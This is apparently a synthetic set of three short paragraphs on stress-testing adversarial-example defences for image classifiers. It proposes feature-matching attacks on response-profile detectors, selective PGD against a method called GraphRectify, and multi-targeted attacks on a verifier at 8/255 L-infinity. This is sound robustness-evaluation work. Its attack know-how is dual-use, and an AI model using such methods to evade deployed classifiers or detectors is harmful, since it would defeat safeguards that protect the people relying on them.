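Feature matching would be the most informative test of response profiles. All 43 numbers come from the embeddings of the image and three slightly altered copies, and the classifier's label also depends on the image's embedding. An attacker would therefore have to match all four embeddings to those of an ordinary image from another class. Only an experiment can show how close an attacker can get within the budget.

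A tester should attack GraphRectify with selective PGD, which works on one goal at a time, using gradients through both the old and the new classifier. GraphRectify's main claim is that reusing a detector works better than training a new one, so the tester should attack reused and newly trained detectors equally hard. A stronger attack could lower both results but leave the advantage of reuse intact, or it could remove that advantage.

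In the verifier's tests, each attack aimed for one wrong class chosen in advance, so the next step is a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class. The published figures imply a robust accuracy with rejection of roughly 40% at 8/255, which easily passes the halved-distance check. If most of that accuracy remained under the multi-targeted attack, the verifier would be a credible, if modest, defence against L-infinity changes.
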